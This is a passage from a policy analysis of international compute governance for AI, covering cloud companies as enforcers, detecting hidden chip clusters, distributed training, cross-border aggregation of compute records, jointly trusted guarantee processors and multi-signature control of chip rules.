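but each failure stops only a tenth of the chips. The average loss is the same in both cases, while a worldwide shutdown becomes extremely unlikely in the second. The benefit depends on the bodies really being independent. Ten licensors that all use the same software might fail together.

The calculation has different implications if the body's mistake is to allow a training run it should have stopped. If one dangerous model anywhere could harm the whole world, ten separate bodies mean ten opportunities for such a mistake, and the relevant figure is the 18%. The central trade-off is that distributed authority protects better than centralised authority against outages and abuse, but worse against a lax or corrupt enforcer. A single authority is easier to justify for a ban on models that could cause a catastrophe than for ordinary reporting duties, where one missed violation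 does limited damage.

Local enforcers also have knowledge and abilities that a distant authority lacks. A cloud company knows how its customers normally use its services and whether a sudden jump in demand has an innocent explanation. A national regulator can question witnesses in their own language and enter a building under domestic law. BIS needed this kind of help in the Megaspeed investigation.

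States are also more likely to accept controls that they run themselves. A government that joined a system with one worldwide switch would be giving someone else power over the AI in its hospitals, banks and armed forces. China summoned Nvidia over the H20 after American lawmakers had merely called for tracking features, so it would be unlikely to agree to a foreign licensor. Monitored facilities are more acceptable because the chips could stay on the territory of the state that owns them, guarded by its own police. But that would also make it easier for the state to expel the inspectors and keep the chips.

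There are few direct arguments for distributing enforcement, and the closest ones are about building AI models. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) suggest that cheap, collectively owned models could protect people and countries from economic and political disempowerment. They also point out that people could train a model together without moving private data across borders. Similarly, a state may let its own regulator see records that it would never send to a foreign one. But widening access to AI is a separate goal from spreading the authority to enforce rules, and a world with many model builders might need more coordination among its enforcers.

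### Cloud companies as enforcers

Cloud companies are the most developed example of distributed enforcement. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares them to banks and airlines, which governments already require to keep records, verify identities and turn some customers away. It proposes that cloud companies act as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

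As securers, cloud companies protect model weights and training data from theft. They already guard their buildings, update the software that runs their hardware and separate one customer's work from another's. Heim and colleagues judge that these measures are probably enough to stop opportunistic attackers if customers also take care, but not persistent experts with ample resources. A foreign intelligence service would be an attacker of the second kind.

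Record keeping is much easier, because companies need usage data to bill customers. Regulators can use the records to see how demand for compute is changing, trace a computation to a real person or firm, and help investigate accidents. Some duties of this kind already exist for other reasons. The European Union requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy performance, including their installed power and data traffic.

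Verification requires the company to check what a customer has said. Heim and colleagues think companies could confirm the identity of large customers, tell large training runs apart from inference, and estimate the number of operations, mostly with information they already have. Companies could not verify what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer had tested a model for dangerous abilities, without looking at the customer's code and data. Confidential computing might eventually help. It uses protected areas of a processor to prove facts about a computation without revealing its contents.

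Cloud companies can close an account immediately, and they often do so for ordinary breaches of contract. They can also respond more mildly by slowing a computation or reducing a customer's capacity until an investigation is over. This is an advantage over chip export controls, which cannot distinguish between a customer's lawful and unlawful projects. But a company that cannot see a customer's code cannot reliably block one model without affecting the rest of the account.

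Heim and colleagues based much of their plan on the now revoked Executive Order 14110. The American rule of November 2026 restored part of it in another form by requiring data-centre operators to know whether their large customers have headquarters in an embargoed country. The rule does not require operators to check whether training runs are safe.

Some developers have no outside cloud company to monitor them. Meta, for example, runs its own gigawatt-scale cluster, Prometheus, which *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes as part of the infrastructure behind its Muse models. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to a company's internal use of compute, so Meta could not avoid them by saying it had no customers. But Meta would then be checking itself, and the duties would have little effect without an outside auditor. This would move some of the checking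 from the company back to a central regulator.

#### Customers with several providers

A developer may have good reasons to rent computing power from more than one company. OpenAI trains frontier models both at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and on Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. If a developer split a 10²⁶ FLOP training run equally among four companies, each would record 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and none would see that the run had reached the old American reporting threshold.

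Kryś and colleagues call doing this deliberately "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting a large bank deposit into small ones to avoid a report. They expect it to be hard to detect unless cloud companies share information. Heim and colleagues recommend standardised reports that a regulator could combine. Even a complete total would not show how the compute was used, because a customer with 10²⁶ operations across four bills may have trained one large model or fifty small ones. The customer would have to explain the use, and each company would have to check its part of the explanation.

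Closing an account is similarly weak, because a customer whom Microsoft turns away can go to Oracle, or to a smaller company abroad if neither will serve it. Companies could share lists of banned customers, but then one company's mistake could shut an honest developer out of the whole market. Sharing lists would in effect centralise power over compute without creating a body to hear appeals.

### Finding hidden chips

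Cloud records and monitored facilities cover only chips that somebody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten's July 2026 analysis concentrates on undeclared chips. They start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control, and they divide the task into three sub-problems: keeping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that new chips go to monitored facilities, and finding existing chips that are hidden.

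They then compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only the proposal by Scher and colleagues would gather chips into monitored facilities. Of the 34 kinds of policy in these proposals, 15 deal with chips that are already under control and only 8 with finding hidden ones. Two proposals contain no policy for finding hidden chips. One is the Compute Pause Button, which Koopmanschap had helped write a year earlier.

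Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, the search for hidden chips will fail before monitoring or chip tracking does. If monitoring fails, the operator can cut the power, and if chip tracking fails, governments can halt production at a handful of factories. These last resorts are reliable, and cluster size has little effect on them. The search has no equivalent, because nobody can cut the power to a site they haven't found. Smaller sites are also harder to find because they leave fewer traces and resemble many more ordinary buildings.

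#### Why satellites stop at about 10 megawatts

An H100 needs roughly a kilowatt, including its share of the other equipment in the server, so 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts. Almost all of this power turns into heat, which operators at this scale remove with cooling towers or large water-cooled machines that satellites can see. The chips would fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is a strong sign of a data centre.

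Cooling equipment may not reveal a small site. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled equipment as many other commercial buildings, and a hundred fit into a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling. A power company would notice a constant load of 10 megawatts in its records, but the load could also come from a factory or cryptocurrency mine.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open-source study by Joshua Clymer, who tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are too few to establish a firm limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites. But the study did not test sites that somebody had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think concealment could work even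 for 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though it would be difficult at the upper end.

How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. The next table shows how long a site with 10,000 H100s would take to reach the limits above which four of the eight proposals ban training, again assuming it runs at a third of peak speed. The other four don't set a number.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Time needed with 10,000 H100s |
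|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 42 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | 18 days |
| *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* (both 2025) | 10²⁷ FLOP | 4.8 years |

Satellites could do most of the monitoring for a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, because anyone trying to break it within six months would need nearly 100,000 H100s at one or more sites. They would be far from sufficient for a ban at 10²⁴. Ball estimates that algorithms improve fivefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years. Violations that were easy to detect when an agreement began would therefore become hard to detect within a few years, unless the agreement also slowed research on algorithms.

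A run on this scale is already under way in public. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters (weights) in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) lists 1 December as the planned end of the first and longest phase. According to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), the run uses 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips and will take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If a rack draws 140 kilowatts, the whole system needs about 1.5 megawatts. An academic project has therefore gone well past the limit in the strictest proposed ban with a machine that satellites would probably miss. Outsiders can follow this run because the researchers publish their code and results as they go, but they would need another way to detect a secret run of the same size.

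Sales records and informants are the main alternatives. Epoch AI has not traced all of the world's AI chips to their owners, but Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest can be traced too. They estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. This is not very reassuring, since a million H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than two days. The hidden stock should matter less with time if new chips go only to monitored facilities, because it would stop growing while its chips aged and broke down. Finding hidden chips would then mainly be a problem in the first years of an agreement.

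### Training across many sites

The estimates above treat each site separately, but developers can increasingly train one model across several sites. In the usual method, data parallelism, many copies of the model each train on a different part of the data. After every small batch, the copies exchange and average their proposed changes to the weights so that they stay identical. This requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take about 5,000 years to train this way over ordinary home internet connections.

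Low-communication methods let copies of a model train alone for longer before they compare results. In the best-known one, DiLoCo, each copy can process up to 500 batches between exchanges, which reduces traffic 500-fold with only a small loss of quality. Developers can also compress what the copies send. More compute is wasted as the number of participants grows. Going from one group of machines to eight wastes about a third of the training compute, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 groups would need six times as much compute as a single data centre to get the same result.

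Kryś and colleagues distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several sites, and decentralised training, in which many participants contribute machines without a central coordinator. This matters for enforcement because only distributed training has a coordinator whom a government can order to stop.

#### One company, several data centres

Large companies train across sites mainly because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same for Gemini 1.5. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated network that joins the sites into one larger system, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* explains that they can support a single training job.

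These companies have their own fast cables but may not need them much longer. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centres can provide. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the paper's method achieved an average accuracy of 64.1%, compared with 64.4% for conventional training.

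Training across connected data centres is hard to hide, since each site is enormous and the company's managers are well known. But it can undermine rules that measure one building at a time. Executive Order 14110 set its limit on the capacity of a cluster in a single data centre, so two connected sites could each have stayed below it. BIS avoided this mistake in November 2026 by counting "linked" data centres together.

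Spreading a training run across countries also makes a shutdown by one state less effective. Google DeepMind's researchers disabled whole groups of machines during training, and the rest carried on and took the missing groups back when they returned. The researchers wanted protection against hardware failures, but the same property would let a company with sites in three countries continue a run, more slowly, if one government cut the power to its site. To end the run, that government would need the cooperation of the company or the other governments.

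#### Volunteers on the internet

Decentralised training runs are much smaller. In July 2026, *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, described a model with 8.6 billion parameters that 330 contributors trained in 40 days. Contributors could join or leave at any time, and most used consumer graphics cards. The system was 63% as efficient as a comparable one built from H100s in a data centre. The run took about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, estimated from the number of parameters and the amount of training text.

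The largest documented run of this type trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. *Covenant-72B* (2026) described it in March as the largest collaborative decentralised run to date. Rahman estimates that it used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and about half the limit Scher and colleagues propose. Their proposed agreement would allow both Covenant-72B and the Pluralis model but subject them to monitoring, and it isn't clear whom the inspectors would visit.

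The compute gap between decentralised and frontier training runs may shrink. Epoch AI found that the compute in the largest decentralised runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, a thousandfold gap would close in about five years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, and does not expect decentralised training to catch up this decade, because volunteers would have to pool an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is similar to the compute used to train GPT-4 and 25 times less than that used for Grok 4.

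#### Which controls it weakens

Training across many sites weakens rules based on the size of a site the most. A registration threshold or a satellite search can miss every part of a run that would be obvious in one place. Limits on the networking between chips, which are part of the Compute Pause Button, also become much less effective. Al Ramiah and colleagues concede this, since by 2025 Google DeepMind had already reduced the necessary connection speeds about a hundredfold.

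Training runs become harder to stop mainly when they are decentralised. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which participants find one another and replace machines that fail, so that no single party can end the training. They noted in July 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralised. In the meantime, a government could still act against the companies that write the software or organise the payments, though the participants might carry on without them.

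Controls on chips hold up much better when training is distributed, because spreading a run over many sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs and usually increases it. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect export controls to remain relevant and the largest companies to stay ahead. An operating licence would also work wherever a chip was located, provided the chip had the mechanism to enforce it. Consumer graphics cards would be a gap, because most proposals cover only specialised AI chips. Rahman concludes that thresholds for site size are not enough alone, but that chip registries combined with whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work could make it possible to monitor distributed training again.

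Chip registries and the detection of split training runs require more pooling of information, because a registry is useful only if it covers nearly all chips, and a split run is visible only to someone who can see most of its parts. The body that pools this information doesn't also need the power to cut off compute. A central office could combine the records and alert national regulators and cloud companies, which would keep that power. This would limit abuse, but any one of them could ignore the alert. It remains unclear how to make local enforcers act on shared evidence quickly enough without giving the body that collects it control over everyone's chips.

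## Making controls work across borders

A central office can combine compute records from several countries only if it can read them, match those that belong to the same customer and trust whoever produced them. Controls are interoperable when they can accept and act on each other's evidence and decisions, even if different states or firms run them or they cover different types of chip. Interoperability has technical, procedural and legal layers.

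The technical layer concerns evidence from machines. To check an attestation from a foreign chip, a verifier's software must read its format, hold the manufacturer's public key and interpret the numbers. A verifier that has only Nvidia's and Google's keys cannot check an attestation from a Huawei chip. Even a valid count can mislead if it omits the number format the chip used.

The procedural layer covers work that people do, such as inspections and customer checks. A Brazilian regulator might accept a Kenyan inspector's count of the chips in a data centre instead of sending its own team, if both countries use the same method to choose which racks to open.

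At the legal layer, states set compatible thresholds and give effect to each other's decisions. Malaysia offers a one-sided example. In 2025, under American pressure, it began to require permits for shipments of AI chips of American origin. In October 2026 it intercepted $12.2 million worth of servers falsely declared as electric components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Malaysian officials were applying their own law, but they were also supporting an American control that BIS has no power to enforce in a Malaysian port.

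Countries with different rules can still make their controls work together if they accept the same evidence. Suppose Kenya requires developers to report training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and Japan only those above 10²⁵. If both countries accept the same signed count of operations from the same chips, each can compare it with its own threshold. Identical laws don't guarantee this, because countries that share them may still reject each other's evidence.

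Dependence on one supplier can look like interoperability. If every country bought its chips from Nvidia, all attestations would have the same format and rely on keys that Nvidia had certified. Checks would work across borders until Nvidia, or the American government, decided to stop certifying one country's chips. A useful test of interoperability is whether a country could change suppliers and still have other countries accept its attestations.

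### One training run in four countries

Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and splits the work equally among cloud companies in France, Japan, India and Canada. Each company would supply 7.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes about 1,460 H100s running for 90 days at a third of peak speed (the same assumptions as in the earlier examples). Each site would draw about 1.5 megawatts, so satellites would probably miss all four.

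Now suppose that all four countries require cloud companies to report any customer who uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The training run uses three times that much in total, but no company has to report it because each company's share is below the limit. Even though the rules are identical, they fail because nobody adds up the computing power used across the four countries.

The EU's AI Act instead places the duty on the developer, or "provider", of the model. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the act presumes that it has "high impact capabilities", and the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Splitting the work does not avoid these duties, because the compute is counted per model. However, the developer supplies the count, and Ansari found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had an independent technical way to check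 such figures.

Other rules count different things, so the same training run can be above one limit and far below another:

| Rule | What it counts | Limit | Does the example exceed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on cloud companies in the example | Compute that one company supplies to one customer | 10²⁵ FLOP | No |
| EU AI Act | All compute used to train a model offered in Europe | 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
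| Executive Order 14110 (revoked), models | All compute used to train an American developer's model | 10²⁶ operations | No |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked), clusters | Peak speed of one cluster with fast networking | 10²⁰ operations per second | No (about 3% of the limit at each site) |
| American remote-access rule | Chip capacity serving firms from embargoed countries | About 760 H100s | At all four sites if the developer is Chinese; otherwise no |

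Even when two rules both limit "compute", a regulator cannot assume that a report under one will satisfy the other. The differences may also grow. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, which would exclude this model. The AI Act allows such changes but has no formula for them, so other countries could not predict when to adjust their own limits.

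#### Who could add up the total

The developer knows the total but may have a reason to understate it. Each cloud company knows only its own quarter of it. A regulator in one of the four countries could work out the total if the other three shared their records, and so could a central office that received all four sets.

If a developer split about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of computing equally among four cloud companies, none would reach a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so regulators would need an earlier warning. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies track each customer's chip-hours and give a warning at set fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. If the warning level were half the threshold, all four companies would give one. The developer could avoid this by using seven companies, each supplying about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the warning level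 were a tenth of the threshold, the developer would need more than 30 companies to avoid it, but regulators would also receive records about many more ordinary customers.

Records shared across borders would have to identify the customer and its ultimate parent company, the chips the customer used and for how long, the number format, and the training run. They would not need to include model weights, training data or code, but they would still be commercially sensitive, because a competitor or a rival government could use them to learn when a large training run had begun and how big it was.

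Regulators could keep some of this secret with a standard cryptographic method. The French regulator adds a large random number to its figure and sends the sum to the Japanese regulator, which adds its own figure and passes the result to India. The Indian regulator does the same and passes the new sum to Canada. The Canadian regulator adds the last figure and returns the sum to the French regulator, which subtracts the random number and announces the total. No regulator sees another country's figure. In this simple version, two regulators could work out a third one's figure by sharing the numbers they saw, but more elaborate versions resist this.

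Adding up the developer's computing use across the four countries is the easy part. If the developer rented through four subsidiaries with different names, the regulators would first have to discover that all four accounts belonged to it. The total would also be wrong if a cloud company lied to its regulator or one regulator lied to the others. Guarantee processors could avoid many of these problems, because only their signed total would have to cross a border. But all four countries would have to trust the processors, regardless of who made them.

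### Hardware that rivals could both trust

A country can enforce its export controls with hardware that the restricted countries don't trust, but both rivals must trust hardware meant to prove one's good behaviour to the other. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect an international body to begin with an interim standard based on existing technology. For a permanent standard, they describe three approaches: reviewing an existing design, creating a new one together, and having each bloc supply a redundant part.

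Reviewing an existing design would probably be the fastest and cheapest option. However, the security features of commercial chips are often tied to the manufacturer's other proprietary systems, so a government would find it hard to make other manufacturers copy them. Companies also rush new chips to market and design them to resist attackers less determined than a foreign intelligence service.

Open-source designs avoid some of these problems. OpenTitan is a design for a separate root-of-trust chip, and Caliptra is one for a root of trust built into a larger processor. Any government can examine them and any manufacturer can use them. According to Ansari, Petrie and colleagues recommend either as a basis for the guarantee processor. But an open design can still have a national origin. Caliptra was started by four American companies, AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

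Reviewers may also miss a weakness that a designer planted. Aarne and Petrie cite Dual_EC_DRBG, an American standard for generating random numbers. Its text was public, but whoever chose certain constants in it might have been able to predict the supposedly random output, and many people suspect that the US National Security Agency arranged this. A Chinese reviewer who knows this history would want a reason for every constant in a design.

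**Designing something new together** makes planted weaknesses harder to hide, because each side has to justify its choices while the others can still object. Aarne and Petrie think joint design may be most necessary for the tamper-proof enclosure. Engineers can prove mathematically that some software and chip logic matches its specification, but they have no comparable proof that nobody can drill into an enclosure undetected. A joint project would be slow, though, and intelligence agencies might not want to share what they know about breaking into such enclosures.

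**Redundant components** suit blocs that cannot cooperate so closely. An American and a Chinese guarantee processor would both implement the same specification, and every message to or from the AI chip would pass through both. If their outputs differed, the device would lock. A backdoor in one side's processor could not then produce a false statement or approve a forbidden computation, because the other processor's output would not match. Both blocs must still trust the component that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest protecting it with several nested enclosures, each from a different bloc.

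In this arrangement, however, a false disagreement also locks the device, so a hidden trigger in either processor could shut down the other side's chips. Suppose each processor independently has a 5% chance of containing a usable backdoor. Forging a statement would roughly require backdoors in both processors, which has a probability of 0.05² = 0.25%. A shutdown requires a backdoor in at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%. Redundancy therefore makes the evidence much more reliable but the chips somewhat less reliable. It is better suited to devices that only verify claims than to devices that a hospital or an army depends on.

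Aarne and Petrie consider redundancy acceptable even if, for example, it raises overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. In a cheaper variant, each bloc makes the enclosures for the other's chips, because it wants enclosures that the other cannot open. They reject this arrangement for the guarantee processor itself, because a bloc could plant a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

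Countries outside both blocs could benefit from the rivalry. Indonesia, for example, could trust a device with both an American and a Chinese processor without trusting either government, as long as it believed the two would not collude.

### Checking what leaves the factory

A trusted design helps only if the factory actually builds it. Aarne and Petrie propose stationing a representative of each major bloc at every facility, and locking some manufacturing machines so that they produce only the agreed design unless a representative of the international body authorises a change. A party other than the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps 1 in 1,000, much more thoroughly, including by taking detailed images of the circuits.

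If a factory slips *n* compromised devices into its output and inspectors sample a fraction *p* of everything, the chance that they pick at least one compromised device is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1,000 compromised devices and a sample of 1 in 1,000, the chance of picking at least one compromised device is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. (Aarne and Petrie also give 63%, but a footnote mislabels the formula as the chance of picking none.) This is also the chance of detection if the test always recognises a compromised device. If it recognised only half of them, the chance of detection would fall to 39%.

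| Compromised devices | Chance that a sample of 1 in 1,000 catches at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

The protection this gives depends on the cheat's goal. The training run in the four-country example needs about 5,850 H100s, so a state that tried it secretly on compromised devices would almost certainly fail. But one compromised device may be enough to copy a powerful model's weights out of the protected system, and the sample would catch a single device only once in a thousand attempts.

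Distributing devices to customers at random makes cheating harder. If a state buys 5% of the devices and cannot choose which ones it gets, the factory must compromise about 20,000 devices to deliver 1,000 compromised ones to that state. A sample of 1 in 1,000 devices would then almost certainly include a compromised one. Neither bloc should control the random choice. Each could commit to a secret number in advance, and the inspectors could use the sum to select the devices.

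Sampling at the factory cannot show what owners do to devices later, so Aarne and Petrie propose keeping a registry of chips and sending inspectors to check randomly chosen ones for tampering. An owner would probably switch a device off before opening it, so devices could also record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps.

### Older chips, other chips and checks from outside

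Millions of chips already in use have no guarantee processor. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' sales records and existing government registries. Owners would then send some chips back for refitting. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of the processor in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Chips that were not refitted would stay on the registry, and inspectors would check that nobody was collecting them into large clusters. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, because few large companies use them for AI and governments could not realistically recall them.

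New chips from other suppliers are a more lasting problem. Google, Amazon and Huawei all design their own, so even a purely American system would have to cover several chip families. No technical mechanism could stop a country with its own factories from making chips without the processor. States would have to keep negotiating which chips needed the processor. Aarne and Petrie regard the American export rules as proof that a workable definition of an advanced chip is possible, because buyers responded to the 2023 version by smuggling chips instead of finding legal ways around it.

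Checks from outside the chip don't require agreement on whose processor to trust. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and measure network traffic whether the chips come from Nvidia or Huawei. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Inspections and cameras could start immediately, while most of the other methods they examined need years of research.

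One of these methods is compute accounting. The operator of a data centre declares what its chips have done, and inspectors verify a selection of the declared work. The operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A site with 10,000 H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A secret 10²⁵ FLOP run at a third of peak speed would need about 4.2 million of them, so the operator would have to account for more than 80% of the total. If four such sites in four countries could share the run, each would need to hide only a quarter as much, and each operator would have to account for more than 95%. Inspectors therefore need a stricter standard for each site if a run could be split across borders.

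Inspectors would need a data centre to rerun part of the declared work, and both sides would have to trust it not to leak the code and data. This brings back the problem of trusted hardware, but two rivals may find it easier to agree on one guarded building than on a component inside millions of chips.

Another option is to limit the connections between groups of chips. In an example by Scher and Thiergart, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything else. The slow link can carry text answers to users but not the updates that copies of a model exchange during ordinary training. Working alone, 128 H100s would need almost four years to perform 10²⁵ operations. However, the limit would have to be very strict, because low-communication training methods have cut the traffic needed for training several hundredfold.

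### What governments have agreed so far

The largest current effort among governments is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the EU joined on 25 June 2026, shortly after the Commission adopted its own package on technological sovereignty. According to IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026), more than 20 countries had joined by then, and the United States announced "Pax Pass", a platform to help move high-value goods for AI between partners.

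On 15 November, ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to coordinate how they protect sensitive technology. They were the United States, Britain, Israel, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC respectively, did not sign, nor did Malaysia, through which many chips pass. The declaration proposes five working groups, including one on technology security, but does not specify how the members will carry out their commitments, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

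The most concrete plan for shared checks concerns cargo. In August the State Department invited bids for a "Silicon Highway", a system that would combine customs declarations and shipping records, verify shipments cryptographically and speed up those that qualify. It would start in Panama, and the department proposed to spend up to $50 million. By mid-November, Bureaucracy Times had not been able to confirm that anyone had won the contract. If the system works, customs officers in one country could rely on checks made in another, which is procedural interoperability. It might help catch mislabelled servers like those in Malaysia, but it would not show what chips do after delivery.

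Pax Silica may be moving away from common legal limits on compute. In June, nearly three dozen countries signed a separate declaration that favours pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation (MLex, *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, 2026). These countries could still share information about smuggling, but they are unlikely to agree on a compute threshold for training soon.

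The American AI export programme could make different countries' systems compatible by having the countries buy from the same suppliers. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia for what it now calls "American SI Exports" (SI stands for "super intelligence") and promised them priority export reviews. Nineteen companies, including Microsoft and IBM, lead the consortia, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). Buyers may get systems that work well together, but the arrangement is closer to dependence than to interoperability, judged by whether buyers could change suppliers and keep other countries' acceptance.

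In *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft, not merely approve deals that companies would make anyway. The administration could, for example, reserve priority reviews for consortia whose systems use open attestation formats. Buyers could then add chips from other suppliers later without rebuilding their checks.

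Britain's proposal is broader in membership but less detailed on hardware. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: human control over AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

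The announcement does not mention chips or compute thresholds. Its plan for independent checks could still become procedural interoperability if governments agreed to accept the findings of each other's experts. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whereas Pax Silica excludes China. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain needs the support of both countries. Britain has also signed the San Francisco Declaration, which gives it a voice in the American-led group but may make it less convincing to China as a neutral host.

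### Who gains from a common standard

A published standard can spread power. If the format of an attestation is public, a country without a chip industry can write its own software to check the evidence, and a cloud company can replace Nvidia chips with another maker's without losing its customers' trust. Small states would otherwise have to accept the word of a manufacturer or a powerful ally. Even an American-led arrangement can widen access. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that the diffusion framework of January 2025 would have put India in the middle tier, with a quota, while Pax Silica promises "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology.

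The same analysis says Pax Silica appears to be the front end of an effort to promote American technology and contain China's. This supports the opposite view, that common standards give power to whoever writes them. Those who write them decide which chips are covered, what those chips must report and which existing products already comply. A company whose chips need no changes gains a lead over competitors that must redesign theirs. Private firms may end up making such choices, as could happen with the Silicon Highway, where the State Department named no preferred standard for connecting the systems and left applicants to suggest their own.

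China objects to being left out. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) argues that a handful of countries should not decide who may take part in AI governance. The newspaper is state-run, and China has an obvious interest in selling its own chips abroad. But the complaint has merit, because China will probably not open its data centres under rules it had no part in writing, and a verification system that excludes Huawei's chips can give the other members little information about Chinese AI.

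A data format gives the people who wrote it little lasting power if everyone can read it and nobody can change it alone. Maintaining the list of manufacturers' keys that verifiers accept would give someone much more power. Whoever maintained it could remove Huawei's keys and immediately make every attestation from its chips useless abroad. The chips would keep running, but their owners could no longer prove that they were following the rules, and other states might punish them. Like SWIFT, the list would be a hub that could be used to exclude participants. Yet someone must be able to remove a stolen key within hours, before a thief can sign thousands of false statements with it. Designers have to find a way to allow this without letting the same person or state disqualify a rival's chips for political reasons.

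## Sharing authority among states

Whoever can change the rules that chips enforce has power over every chip that accepts the change. States can share this power by programming the chips to accept only changes that several states have signed.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how a guarantee processor would check the signatures. The processor stores a list of authorised signers with their public keys. When an update arrives, it computes a short fingerprint of the file and goes through the attached signatures one at a time. It skips any signer who is not on the list or has already been counted, and checks the remaining signatures against the public keys. It accepts the update once it has found *k* valid signatures from the *n* authorised signers. An update can also change the list of signers or the number *k*, so states that can change this voting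 rule can eventually change everything else.

Minor updates, such as adjusting a number within an agreed range, could need fewer signatures than replacing all the software. In an emergency, any two signers might be able to suspend a manufacturer's stolen key for a week, while removing it permanently would take seven of nine. A suspension for political reasons would then lapse quickly, provided the same two signers could not keep renewing it.

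### Unanimity and voting

Aarne and Petrie start from a simple arrangement in which a few approvers, each a state or bloc, must all sign every change to the rules. Smaller states could act together as one approver. Unanimity keeps any government from using the rules for its own political ends, but it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules are. If China and the European Union want to ban a dangerous training method and the United States doesn't, the chips will continue to allow it. Each additional approver makes agreement slower and less likely.

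The alternative is to require *k* of *n* votes. If a group with *b* votes refuses to sign, *n* − *b* votes remain. The group blocks the update if this is less than *k*, so *b* must be greater than *n* − *k*. The smallest whole number that satisfies this is

b = n − k + 1.

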